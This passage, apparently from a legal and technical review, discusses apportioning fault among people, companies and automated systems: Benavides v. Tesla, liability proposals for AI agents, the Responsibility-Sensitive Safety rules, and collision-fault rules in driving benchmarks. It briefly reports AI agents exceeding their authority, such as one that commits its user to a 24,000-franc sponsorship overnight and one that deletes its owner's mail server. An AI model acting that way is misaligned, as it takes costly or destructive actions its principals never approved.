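Even in a score, dividing fault this way goes wrong in one situation, where one party had a duty to protect the victim from another. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) discusses the Nebraska case *Brandon v. County of Richardson*. The victim reported a rape by two men to the sheriff's department, which made no arrests, and the men committed murder within a week. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had a duty to protect the victim. The trial court then found the county negligent but assigned 85% of the non-economic damages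 to the murderers. The county owed $17,360.97 out of about $86,000.

The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that division because state law did not allow courts to apportion damages between negligent and intentional wrongdoers. Bublick argues that comparing the two can effectively repeal the duty to protect, because a worse attacker leaves a smaller share for the person who should have stopped the attack. Section 14 of the apportionment volume deals with this problem by making someone who fails to protect a victim from a specific risk of intentional harm liable for the attacker's share as well.

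A tester could extend that rule to mistakes. Suppose a grader assigns 40% of the invoice loss to the agent that miscopied the number, 40% to the agent under test and 20% to the person whom the approver represents. Under an ordinary division, the agent under test is responsible for 4,000 euros. If its task was specifically to catch copying errors, the extended rule also makes it responsible for the copying agent's share, for a total of 8,000 euros.

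### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known recent division of fault between a person and an automated system comes from a crash in Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

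McGee admitted that he had not been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, and he knew that driving safely was his responsibility even with Autopilot on. Both sides agreed that meeting that responsibility could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The evidence against Tesla concerned what it allowed McGee to do. Its manual restricted Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let drivers use it on roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither warned McGee nor applied its emergency brakes. In three months of ownership he had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, which he often dealt with by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

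Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial but let other claims go to a jury (Fortune, 2025). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Tesla had successfully blamed the driver in an earlier trial, where the driver was the plaintiff and had been drinking. In the case before Judge Bloom, the victims were bystanders.

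In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. According to Reuters reporter Jonathan Stempel, Tesla owed compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Together, those sums are 33% of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not depend on its percentage of the fault.

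The jury assigned Tesla its 33% share without finding that the company was careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group that supports Tesla's appeal, notes that the plaintiffs' case went to trial only on strict liability, which requires a defective product but no proof of negligence. The jury was therefore comparing a driver's conduct with a product's design. Strict liability is closer to negligence than this suggests, because one of Florida's tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced foreseeable risks.

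In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Stempel quotes her ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers do not insure everyone against reckless drivers. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other industry groups, makes the broadest case for reversal. The plaintiffs had identified three missing features: software that blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The brief argues that none of these was standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for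 objects outside the lane could make a car stop for nonexistent threats and cause a collision with the car behind.

That last point raises the same issue as the braking case, and it is a fair objection to one of the three features, but not to the driver-monitoring camera. The argument from industry practice is weaker, because in negligence law following custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. After an earlier fatal crash, US accident investigators had also recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better.

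Causation is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. Their own experts accepted that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and drivers without Autopilot have crashed at the same junction. The plaintiffs answer that he relied on the car. McGee testified that he thought it would stop for a parked vehicle, and one of their experts believed he reached for the phone because he trusted the car to cope. If so, his inattention was one of the risks that made the design unsafe, and under the approach in sections 19 and 34 it would not relieve Tesla of liability. If he would have reached for the phone anyway, the result depends on whether better monitoring or braking would have prevented the crash.

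On punitive damages, Judge Bloom had ruled before trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit. The Washington Legal Foundation replies that Tesla complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and bore the smaller share of fault. It argues that punitive damages should in any case be no higher than the compensatory damages, or about $43 million. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed or, failing that, punitive damages limited to three times the compensatory award, about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

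### Proposals for AI agents

In *Benavides*, the human was supposed to supervise the machine throughout. Many AI agents work for hours without supervision, so lawyers have begun to ask how the existing rules should apply to them.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes starting from the interaction log, a timed record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. A court would take the particular step that did the harm and ask whether a chain of subgoals connects it to something the user wanted. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. The answers sort the step into one of three types:

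- In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product-liability law applies.
- In collaborative planning, either the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the user acts on the agent's advice. The closest legal models are independent contractors and professional advisers.
- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues a goal the user never accepted. The user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

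In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a means to something Heyneman wanted. The developer or deployer may be liable if nothing capped the agent's spending or made it ask first. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given it general authority to make payments.

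A human contractor who chooses a harmful method can be sued for it, but an AI agent has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. Yao therefore transfers the liability to the companies that built or deployed the agent. A tester doesn't need to do this and can score the agent's choice of method directly.

Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require developers' systems to ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show users how uncertain their advice is, check regularly that they are still pursuing the user's goals, and keep tamper-evident logs. If logs are missing, a court could draw adverse inferences about whoever controlled them. Auditors could check for these features without judging every output, but a feature can be present and still be useless, like the confirmation step in the invoice case, where a scripted approver approves everything.

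Under a California law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that other people were at fault. The law does not specify how to divide the loss.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a non-binding statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with such harm, and several of its points concern shared fault.

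The statement accepts that contributory negligence can reduce compensation for harm from AI, for instance when a user ignores warnings or fails to step in once errors appear. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes its position that this can "reduce but not extinguish liability". Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* describes an example of a duty that an organisation can't delegate, in which a hospital trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool remains liable to the patient but can seek a contribution from the developer. The final statement also discusses "material contribution", an exception to the but-for test that may allow a claimant to succeed by showing that the defendant's breach contributed more than negligibly to the damage. Even so, the Law Gazette reported that the statement warns of "liability gaps" where nobody can prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

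Singapore's working group considered closing such gaps with strict liability. Several companies in the supply chain could be liable to the victim without proof of fault, and then divide the cost according to how much control each had. Some members objected that this would treat careful and careless developers alike and so discourage care. In the economic model of accidents, however, strict liability still encourages care, because a careful developer has fewer accidents to pay for. They also objected that the losses from a general-purpose agent have no clear limit, which is harder to answer. IMDA's listed options include capping damages and restricting strict liability to high-risk uses.

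### From a court to a score

These rules assume that wrongdoers are people or companies. When an actor in a test is a script, the tester has to decide whom, if anyone, it represents. A script that imitates a careless employee can receive the share of fault such an employee would have, which reduces the share assigned to the agent under test. A car that replays recorded movements is more like a natural force, such as a falling tree. Courts assign no percentage of fault to a natural force, and one careless person whose conduct combined with it can be liable for the whole harm.

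A tester can also drop the damage requirement. If a competent approver catches the error in the invoice case, there is no loss to compensate under negligence law, but the tester can still score the skipped check as a breach.

Under the standard of care, whether the test car in the braking case was at fault depends on how far away the bag was and how well the car could identify it. At 15 m/s, a stop at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 m and a stop at 3.9 m/s² takes about 29 m. If the object appeared 20 m ahead and might have been a child, only hard braking would have stopped the car in time, so the test car did nothing wrong. If it appeared 40 m ahead, the gentler stop would have protected a child equally well, so braking at 6 m/s² was careless. If the car should have recognised the object as a plastic bag, it had no reason to stop.

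In the careless version, where the object is 40 m ahead, suppose the driver behind takes two seconds to react. The gentler stop would have prevented the collision, so the hard braking is a factual cause. Needless hard braking is careless precisely because it risks a collision from behind, so the other driver's inattention is not a superseding cause, and both drivers share the fault.

The driver behind should bear most of the fault. Many US states presume that the rear driver in such a collision was negligent unless the evidence shows otherwise. This driver was also following too closely: a gap of 20 m at 15 m/s is 1.3 seconds, and a common rule of thumb is two. With a two-second gap of 30 m, even this driver would have stopped just in time. A reasonable grader might assign the test car 10% to 30% of the fault, but should assign it none if the hard braking was justified.

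If the car behind is a replay, the test car still bears no responsibility for a justified stop, even though the collision is worse. If the test car braked too hard at 40 m, it is responsible only for the extra damage from an impact with about 44% more energy, because the gentler stop would also have ended in a collision. But if the test car should have recognised the bag and driven on, stopping caused the whole collision. No other person was at fault, so the test car's share rises from at most 30% to 100%, unless the grader decides that a following car that never brakes is not a risk a driver has to consider.

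## Formal fault rules for automated vehicles

Two graders might reasonably assign the test car in the braking case different shares of the fault, such as 10% and 30%. A formal fault rule is meant to give the same answer every time, using measurements that a car's own software can check as it drives. The best-known formal fault rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

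The argument starts with a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, surrounded by other vehicles. If one of them swerves into it, the car can do nothing. Since only staying parked would rule out being hit, a car on the road can guarantee only that it will never be at fault in a collision.

They also doubt that anyone can prove safety by counting miles. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, which is 30 million miles at 30 mph. A system exactly as dangerous as a human would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. Showing that a system is a thousand times safer than a human would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the software. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 1% of that.

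RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut into another lane recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and don't take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

A formal definition of careful driving has to match how people understand the term, and a car has to be able to check whether a manoeuvre meets it without tracing every distant consequence. The definition also has to allow normal traffic, because a car that changed lanes only when nobody behind had to slow down would be careful but would block the road.

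### Safe distance and proper response

The safe distance is the gap that a rear car needs in order to stop in time if the car in front suddenly brakes:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B)

- v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take to start braking.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
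- b is the minimum braking that the rear car must then apply.
- B is the maximum braking that it has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers as it stops. A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance, based on how far two cars could drift towards each other before correcting.

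A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The danger threshold is the moment the situation becomes dangerous. Each car's proper response, which is what it must do next, depends on how the situation became dangerous. If one car came too close behind another in the same lane, the rear car must start braking at b or more within the response time and continue until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than B. If the cars came too close sideways, both must stop moving towards each other.

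A car is responsible for a collision if it did not give its proper response. Both cars can be responsible.

At junctions, a car on the route with priority can drive normally, and a car on the other route must be able to stop before entering. A green light gives a car priority, but the car must still stop for someone who is stuck in the junction if it has room to do so.

### Why compliance prevents collisions

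If two cars in one lane never reverse and start at least the safe distance d apart, the gap between them must fall below d before they can collide.

At the moment the gap falls below d, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the front car brakes at B, because the formula defines d that way. If the rear car gives its proper response, either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without touching the front car. A stopped car must wait for a safe gap before it moves off. Both outcomes return the cars to a safe situation, and the same argument applies to whatever happens next.

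With more lanes and more cars, the argument applies to each pair of cars. Each nearby car limits how the automated car may accelerate or steer, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies all of them. This works only if the limits never conflict, so the basic proper response doesn't require a front car to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind, since the front car may need to brake for a car ahead.

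The proof depends on its assumptions about other drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) compares these assumptions to contracts, which each driver keeps and can expect others to keep. The assumptions leave out some events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly. The car behind may then run into the front car, but it is not responsible.

Hasuo also notes that it is a theorem that a car keeping to the formula will not hit the car in front, while the claim that the car has behaved responsibly rests on an informal argument, because the five rules are written in ordinary language. A court could accept the whole proof and still find that the car should have driven more carefully.

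### The braking case under RSS

Let the response time be 1 second, the maximum acceleration 2 m/s², the minimum braking 4 m/s² and the maximum braking 8 m/s². With both cars travelling at 15 m/s, the safe distance is

15 + 1 + 17² / 8 − 15² / 16 ≈ 38 m.

The following car is only 20 m behind. It was breaking the rule before the bag appeared, because it should already have been braking to open up the gap. If it hits the test car, it is responsible. The test car braked at 6 m/s², within the limit of 8 m/s², so it is not at fault under the basic rules.

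Under the basic rules, unlike in negligence law, the reason the test car braked doesn't matter, so stopping for a bag and stopping for a child get the same result. The rules also make a replayed car responsible if it never brakes, although it has no driver who could be bound by the contract.

The result would be different if the test car had just changed lanes and ended up 20 m in front of the other car. The cars would already have been too close lengthwise, and the test car's sideways movement would have made the situation dangerous. Its proper response would have been to stop moving across. Because it completed the lane change anyway, it would be responsible for any collision before the gap became safe. A tester therefore needs a recording that goes back to the danger threshold, since the last few seconds may not show who created the danger.

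### Who sets the numbers

The safe distance depends heavily on the parameters. In the table, both cars travel at 15 m/s and the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s².

| Response time | Rear car's minimum braking | Front car's maximum braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 38 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 26 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 30 m |
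| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 52 m |

The second row uses Hasuo's example values. A follower at 20 m is too close in every row, but a test car that itself follows at 35 m complies in some rows and is too close in others.

Assuming harder braking by the car in front makes the assumption more likely to hold, but requires bigger gaps between cars. If the assumed braking has no limit, every car ahead counts as stationary, and traffic cannot flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed values. They would allow different values for wet roads and for automated cars that react faster than people.

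Setting the maximum braking too low causes a different problem, because this maximum also limits how hard the front car may brake. If it were set at 5 m/s², the test car would break the rule by braking at 6 m/s², even to avoid hitting a child.

An overview by the engineering standards body IEEE (2022) found only two such values set by regulators. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any situation that requires braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency, and a German rule lets a car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

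IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It lists what a car's safety model must make assumptions about in a set of common traffic situations. When a car is between two others, for example, its model must assume a maximum response time and a minimum level of braking for the driver behind. The standard also covers people who break traffic rules, such as pedestrians who cross against the signal. It defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

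But the standard sets no values for its assumptions. IEEE's companion review of research lists speeds for pedestrians at junctions that range from an average of 1.5 m/s to a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. Two developers can therefore comply with the standard and use very different safe distances. A benchmark that uses the standard's assumptions still has to choose the values, and should publish them.

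A further document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values. In May, IEEE (2026) reported an amendment to the standard that adds situations and types of road user. The working group had eight voting companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox but not Mobileye. IEEE says that the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and that compliance doesn't guarantee a safe system.

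### The duty to avoid an avoidable accident

Rule 5 applies when the other car does not give its proper response. Without this rule, a car could let a collision happen because the other car would be responsible.

In the formal version, a car predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration, or brake to a stop if it is already braking. If the car can find a manoeuvre that avoids a collision on that prediction and restores a safe distance within a set planning time, it must carry it out. The manoeuvre must stay within the usual limits on acceleration, braking and steering, and must not violate the proper response to anyone else.

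Rule 5 may reverse the result for needless braking. The follower at 20 m is already breaking the safe-distance rule. If the road ahead is clear apart from the bag, the test car could accelerate at 2 m/s² and restore a safe gap in about 2.6 seconds. Taken literally, rule 5 requires the test car to accelerate, so braking for the bag breaks the rule. If the object is a child, accelerating would violate the proper response to the child, so the test car may stop. Rule 5 thus distinguishes the bag from the child, which the basic rules do not.

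The literal definition would also make the test car speed up from 54 to about 73 km/h merely because someone was driving too close behind. The accompanying explanation is milder and introduces the duty for cases where the cars will otherwise collide. On that reading, the test car could start braking for the bag but would have to release the brakes once it detected that the car behind wasn't slowing, provided the planning time was long enough. Who is responsible could therefore depend on which reading is used and how long the planning time is.

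### Accidents with no responsible party

Rule 4 of RSS lets a car assume that road users it can't see keep within set speed limits, which can vary with the place and with who has priority. If the car had to assume that a vehicle might be approaching at any speed from behind every building, it could never pull out of a side road.

The same approach lets a car drive on the assumption that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly run out. In *Jackson v Murray*, the UK Supreme Court assigned half the fault to a driver who had made roughly that assumption when approaching a school minibus. A regulator could bring the rule closer to the court's view by setting a higher assumed speed for hidden pedestrians near school minibuses, which would force cars to slow down.

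A car may also assume that drivers it can't see are following the rules, and this creates the hardest case for RSS. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. The red car is heading for a stationary blue car, which the yellow car's driver can't see. The red car swerves at the last moment, and the yellow car hits the blue one.

The yellow car isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the red car would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. The blue car isn't responsible either, because it was standing still. The red car broke the rules, but it wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether it can be blamed.

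They consider requiring the yellow car to leave enough room to stop for a hidden obstacle. At 30 m/s, even with very hard braking of 10 m/s², it would need about 45 m, and drivers on highways commonly leave less. They also prove that no such collision can happen if everyone complies with the rules, but that doesn't help a tester whose scenario includes a red car that didn't comply. Under the but-for test, the red car is a cause of the crash, since the yellow car would have stopped in time if the red car had braked properly. A tester could extend responsibility to cars outside the collision, but would then need a rule for how far back in the chain of causes to go.

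### Faults found by logical analysis

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found a related gap by translating some of the rules into a formal logic of obligation. Because RSS checks cars in pairs, a car has no duty to prevent accidents between two others. If a test car keeps braking for no reason, the car behind may stop safely and then be hit by a third, and the test car bears no responsibility under RSS. They conclude that the rules effectively allow a car to facilitate other people's accidents. This gap is not easy to close, because the proof depends on pairwise checking, which also keeps the calculation fast.

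The right-of-way rule is ambiguous. If it means that no car may proceed unless every other car has given way, a car skidding into a junction on a wet road would have a duty to make the others give way, which is beyond its control. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reword the rule so that a car without the right of way must not proceed. They also give the group of cars a duty to let one car go first, since otherwise they could all wait forever.

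They left out rules 4 and 5, which they considered too vague to formalise. But RSS defines both rules in terms of speeds, distances and accelerations, and their logic deliberately omits the equations of motion. The charge of vagueness applies better to the one-sentence versions of the rules than to the RSS definitions.

*Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) found a more serious problem. RSS gives a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it knows the other car's position and speed without delay, so cars that follow the rules can collide if their information is out of date. A natural repair is to add the delay to the response time. In the braking case, a one-second delay would then raise the safe distance from 38 m to 65 m. Roohi and colleagues thought that any repair would need its own proof. They also left open whether every accident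 has at least one responsible party when cars see each other with a delay.

### Later proofs and current use

Computer-checked proofs have since addressed parts of this problem. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a theorem prover to show that a car with a neural-network controller will not collide with another car in a single lane, unless a crash is already unavoidable at the start. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends a logic for proving programs correct so that it can also describe continuous motion. Each driving situation needs its own rule and proof, but researchers can split a complicated situation into simpler parts. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to rules that also guarantee reaching a goal, such as stopping at the roadside, whereas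 a car that only brakes may avoid a collision but end up stationary in a traffic lane.

None of these proofs helps if the car doesn't detect what is in front of it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) objects that RSS can't guarantee the car will follow rule 1 when its sensors miss another vehicle ahead.

Mobileye still relies on RSS, its own set of rules, which the company's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) names as one of two safety frameworks behind its self-driving system. Nvidia has developed an alternative, which Nistér, Lee and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. It is based on the same principle, that a car can guarantee only its own conduct.

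Other researchers use RSS selectively. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), which classifies the behaviours an automated car should demonstrate, treats RSS thresholds as one of several options for measuring safety margins. *ScenePilot* (2026) generates difficult test scenarios and replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits. The standard distances are deliberately cautious, so they classify as dangerous many situations that a good driver could still escape. A benchmark therefore shouldn't treat every breach of the safe distance as a near miss. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses the RSS rule to space out air taxis, but warns that it doesn't guarantee good traffic flow.

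### Written rules for other AI agents

Unlike cars and air taxis, an agent that pays invoices has no position or speed, but a tester can still write a rule for it. For example, the agent must not submit a payment unless the account number matches the supplier's record, and if the numbers differ, it must hold the payment and ask. If the record is correct and every agent complies, no money goes to the wrong account. In the invoice case, the agent under test broke this rule, and a tester could establish that from the log without estimating percentages of fault.

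Software has no lanes, but RSS also covers parking lots, where it instead limits how quickly a vehicle can turn, accelerate and brake. Each driver can use these limits to work out where another vehicle could be in the next few seconds. Permissions can set similar limits for software agents. If an agent can spend at most 500 euros, other agents can plan around that limit whatever it decides to do. File locks are a partial equivalent of right of way, since they let one program edit a file while the others wait. Locks also need the group duty that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added, because programs can end up waiting for each other indefinitely.

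A substitute for distance is harder to find. The gap between two cars has to shrink before they collide, so measuring it gives warning of every collision. Financial losses have no common warning sign. The rule about account numbers would not catch a duplicate payment, an inflated invoice or a forged supplier record, and each of these would need its own rule.

Stopping is also a less reliable response for AI agents than for vehicles. Braking usually ends the danger on a road, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable. Each kind of task would need its own proper response, and someone would have to show that this response was safe at every step. That is feasible for payments, where the steps are few and the permissions are clear. For an agent with unrestricted access to a computer, like the one that deleted its owner's mail server, there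 may be no useful limit on what other actors have to expect from it.

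## When the other actors cannot react

A rule that blames the car behind for a rear-end collision assumes that the car has a driver, but in log replay it has none and only repeats its recorded movements. The software under test replaces a car that a human drove in the recording, and the replay matches real traffic almost perfectly as long as the test car does what the human did.

### Why replayed traffic hits the test car

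Suppose that in the recording, the human drove at 12 m/s and another car followed 20 m behind at the same speed. If the software drives at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 m every second, and the replayed car hits the test car after ten seconds. Neither the software nor the recorded driver behind it did anything wrong. In one of Li and colleagues' simulated drives, a collision of this kind happened after 5.75 seconds.

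Fixed movements can also help the test car. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the human merge, the replayed car will slow down at the same moment even if the test car barges in.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested replay in 2,636 scenarios where the test car departs from the recording by making a different turn, taking a different position on the road or driving at a different speed. The test car and another vehicle collided in 83% of them. The researchers had looked for departures that would create conflicts, so the figure doesn't show how often replay fails in ordinary tests.

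### Leaving out collisions by rule

The usual remedy is to keep the replay but count only some of the collisions against the test car. The best-known rule comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). The rule penalises the test car only for collisions it could be responsible for.

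| What happened | At-fault collision? | Collision score |
|---|---|---|
| Something hit the test car while it was stationary | No | 1 |
| The test car hit something stationary | Yes | 0 for a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; 0.5 for an object such as a traffic cone |
| The test car hit a moving road user ahead of it | Yes | 0 |
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | No | 1 |
| Side contact while the test car was changing lanes | Yes | 0 |
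| Other side contact | No | 1 |

Hitting two or more objects also scores 0. The rest of the scenario's marks are multiplied by the collision score, so a 0 there makes the whole scenario score 0, however well the car drove otherwise. The rule depends on the positions and movements of the two parties around the time of contact, so a program can apply it to thousands of drives without anyone having to judge what either party should have done.

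Other benchmarks use different rules. Li and colleagues based their score on NAVSIM, a 2024 benchmark in which the other road users also don't react. They count every collision against the test car unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. If another car drifts into the side of a test car that is keeping to its lane, the collision therefore counts against the test car, but it would not under nuPlan's rule.

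*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) starts from nuPlan's rule and adds thresholds. For example, another vehicle is "ahead" if it is within a 60-degree cone in front of the test car, and the test car is changing lanes only if it overlaps two lanes and drifts sideways by more than 0.3 m. The paper also counts the test car as at fault if it is hit from behind while changing lanes, which closes a loophole for cars that cut in.

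Under their rule, the test car is always at fault for contact with pedestrians and cyclists, even though they replay recorded movements and cannot step aside. Read literally, the rule penalises a test car that has already stopped when a recorded pedestrian walks into it. A strict rule makes sense for people who are easily hurt, but this one penalises some contacts that no driver could have prevented. nuPlan has a similar weakness. Even in its version with reacting vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues consider their behaviour too uncooperative to model easily.

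A fault rule may also not affect the final score. In the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, any collision ends the drive, and a drive that ends before the test car reaches its goal scores zero. A test car that is hit from behind through no fault of its own therefore scores the same as one that caused a crash. The rule changes only the rate of at-fault collisions, which is reported separately.

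### The same drives with traffic that reacts

A tester can let the other cars brake instead of sorting the collisions afterwards. Li and colleagues used their simulator, AETHER, to test how much difference this makes. They rebuilt 55 recorded scenes and ran four driving systems in each, from three slightly different starting states. They ran every drive once with replayed traffic and once with reacting traffic. Four runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs.

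A reacting car follows its recorded path at its recorded speed until something blocks the way. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Once the way is clear, the car catches up with its recorded timetable.

The table shows the number of drives with each kind of collision.

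| Driving system | At fault, replay | At fault, reacting | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reacting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Collisions that were not the test car's fault fell from 30% of drives to 1%. At-fault collisions rose slightly for every system, by four percentage points overall (95% confidence interval −2 to 10). Because that interval includes zero, the result does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that replay undercounts the collisions a test car causes.

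Under replay, 98% of the 200 not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions. This follows almost automatically from the rule, which excuses a moving test car only if a faster vehicle hits it from behind. The circumstances of these collisions are more informative, since only 6% followed hard braking and the test car was stationary in only 10%. In most of them, the test car was moving more slowly than the replayed car behind it.

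The experiment's two conditions differ in more than the other cars' ability to brake, because the reacting traffic includes extra vehicles, added whenever fewer than five were moving near the test car. Some of the additional at-fault collisions may have involved those vehicles. The reacting cars never change lanes, and recorded pedestrians follow their original paths in both conditions. Nobody has checked whether the reacting traffic behaves like real drivers.

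Results depend heavily on the choice of traffic model. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with three simple cars, about half of the drives they checked switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated a test unchanged. UniAD's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 after the swap. Because the swap also thinned out the traffic, it is unclear how much of the change came from the cars' behaviour.

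The simulator can cause collisions too. The driving systems steer by simulated camera images, which get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route. Li and colleagues consider the images reliable in 64% of the at-fault collisions with reacting traffic. They attribute these collisions to the driving software and report the rest separately.

### How well simulated drivers react

Researchers recognised the limits of replay well before these benchmarks. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) trained simulated traffic on 1,000 hours of driving logs so that it would respond to the test car. Using this traffic, they found that a driving system trained to imitate humans suffered from causal confusion, meaning that it had learned to respond to things that accompany human actions but don't cause them. Such a system might learn to set off when the car behind starts to move. Under replay,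 the car behind always moves when it did in the log, so the mistake stays hidden. A reacting car would wait for the test car to move first, so both would stay stopped.

Zhang and colleagues compared six newer traffic models by counting the surrounding cars that were at fault for hitting the test car. Replay produced 0.98 such cars per scenario, compared with 0.14 for the best models and 0.62 for the worst.

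Even the best traffic models react less well than common measures of realism suggest. Those measures usually let the model control the test car too, so it can coordinate everyone's movements. Three of the models caused about 0.01 at-fault collisions per scenario when they controlled the test car, but 0.14 when they did not. The models that stayed closest to recorded human driving did not always react best. One model deviated more from the recordings than another but caused less than a quarter as many collisions.

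The test car is therefore wrongly blamed less often when the simulated traffic can react. A fault rule is still needed, because in difficult scenarios simulated drivers will sometimes hit a test car that gave them enough room.

### What a fault filter hides

Counting only at-fault collisions can change which system looks safer. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving systems by self-play, in which copies of one system practise on the same roads, and nudged some of them towards a small sample of human driving. In replayed traffic, the system with no human data collided in 2.7% of scenarios, and the one with ten minutes of human data in 3.9%. Counting only at-fault collisions reversed the order, to 2.1% and 1.4%, though the margins of error for these two rates overlap.

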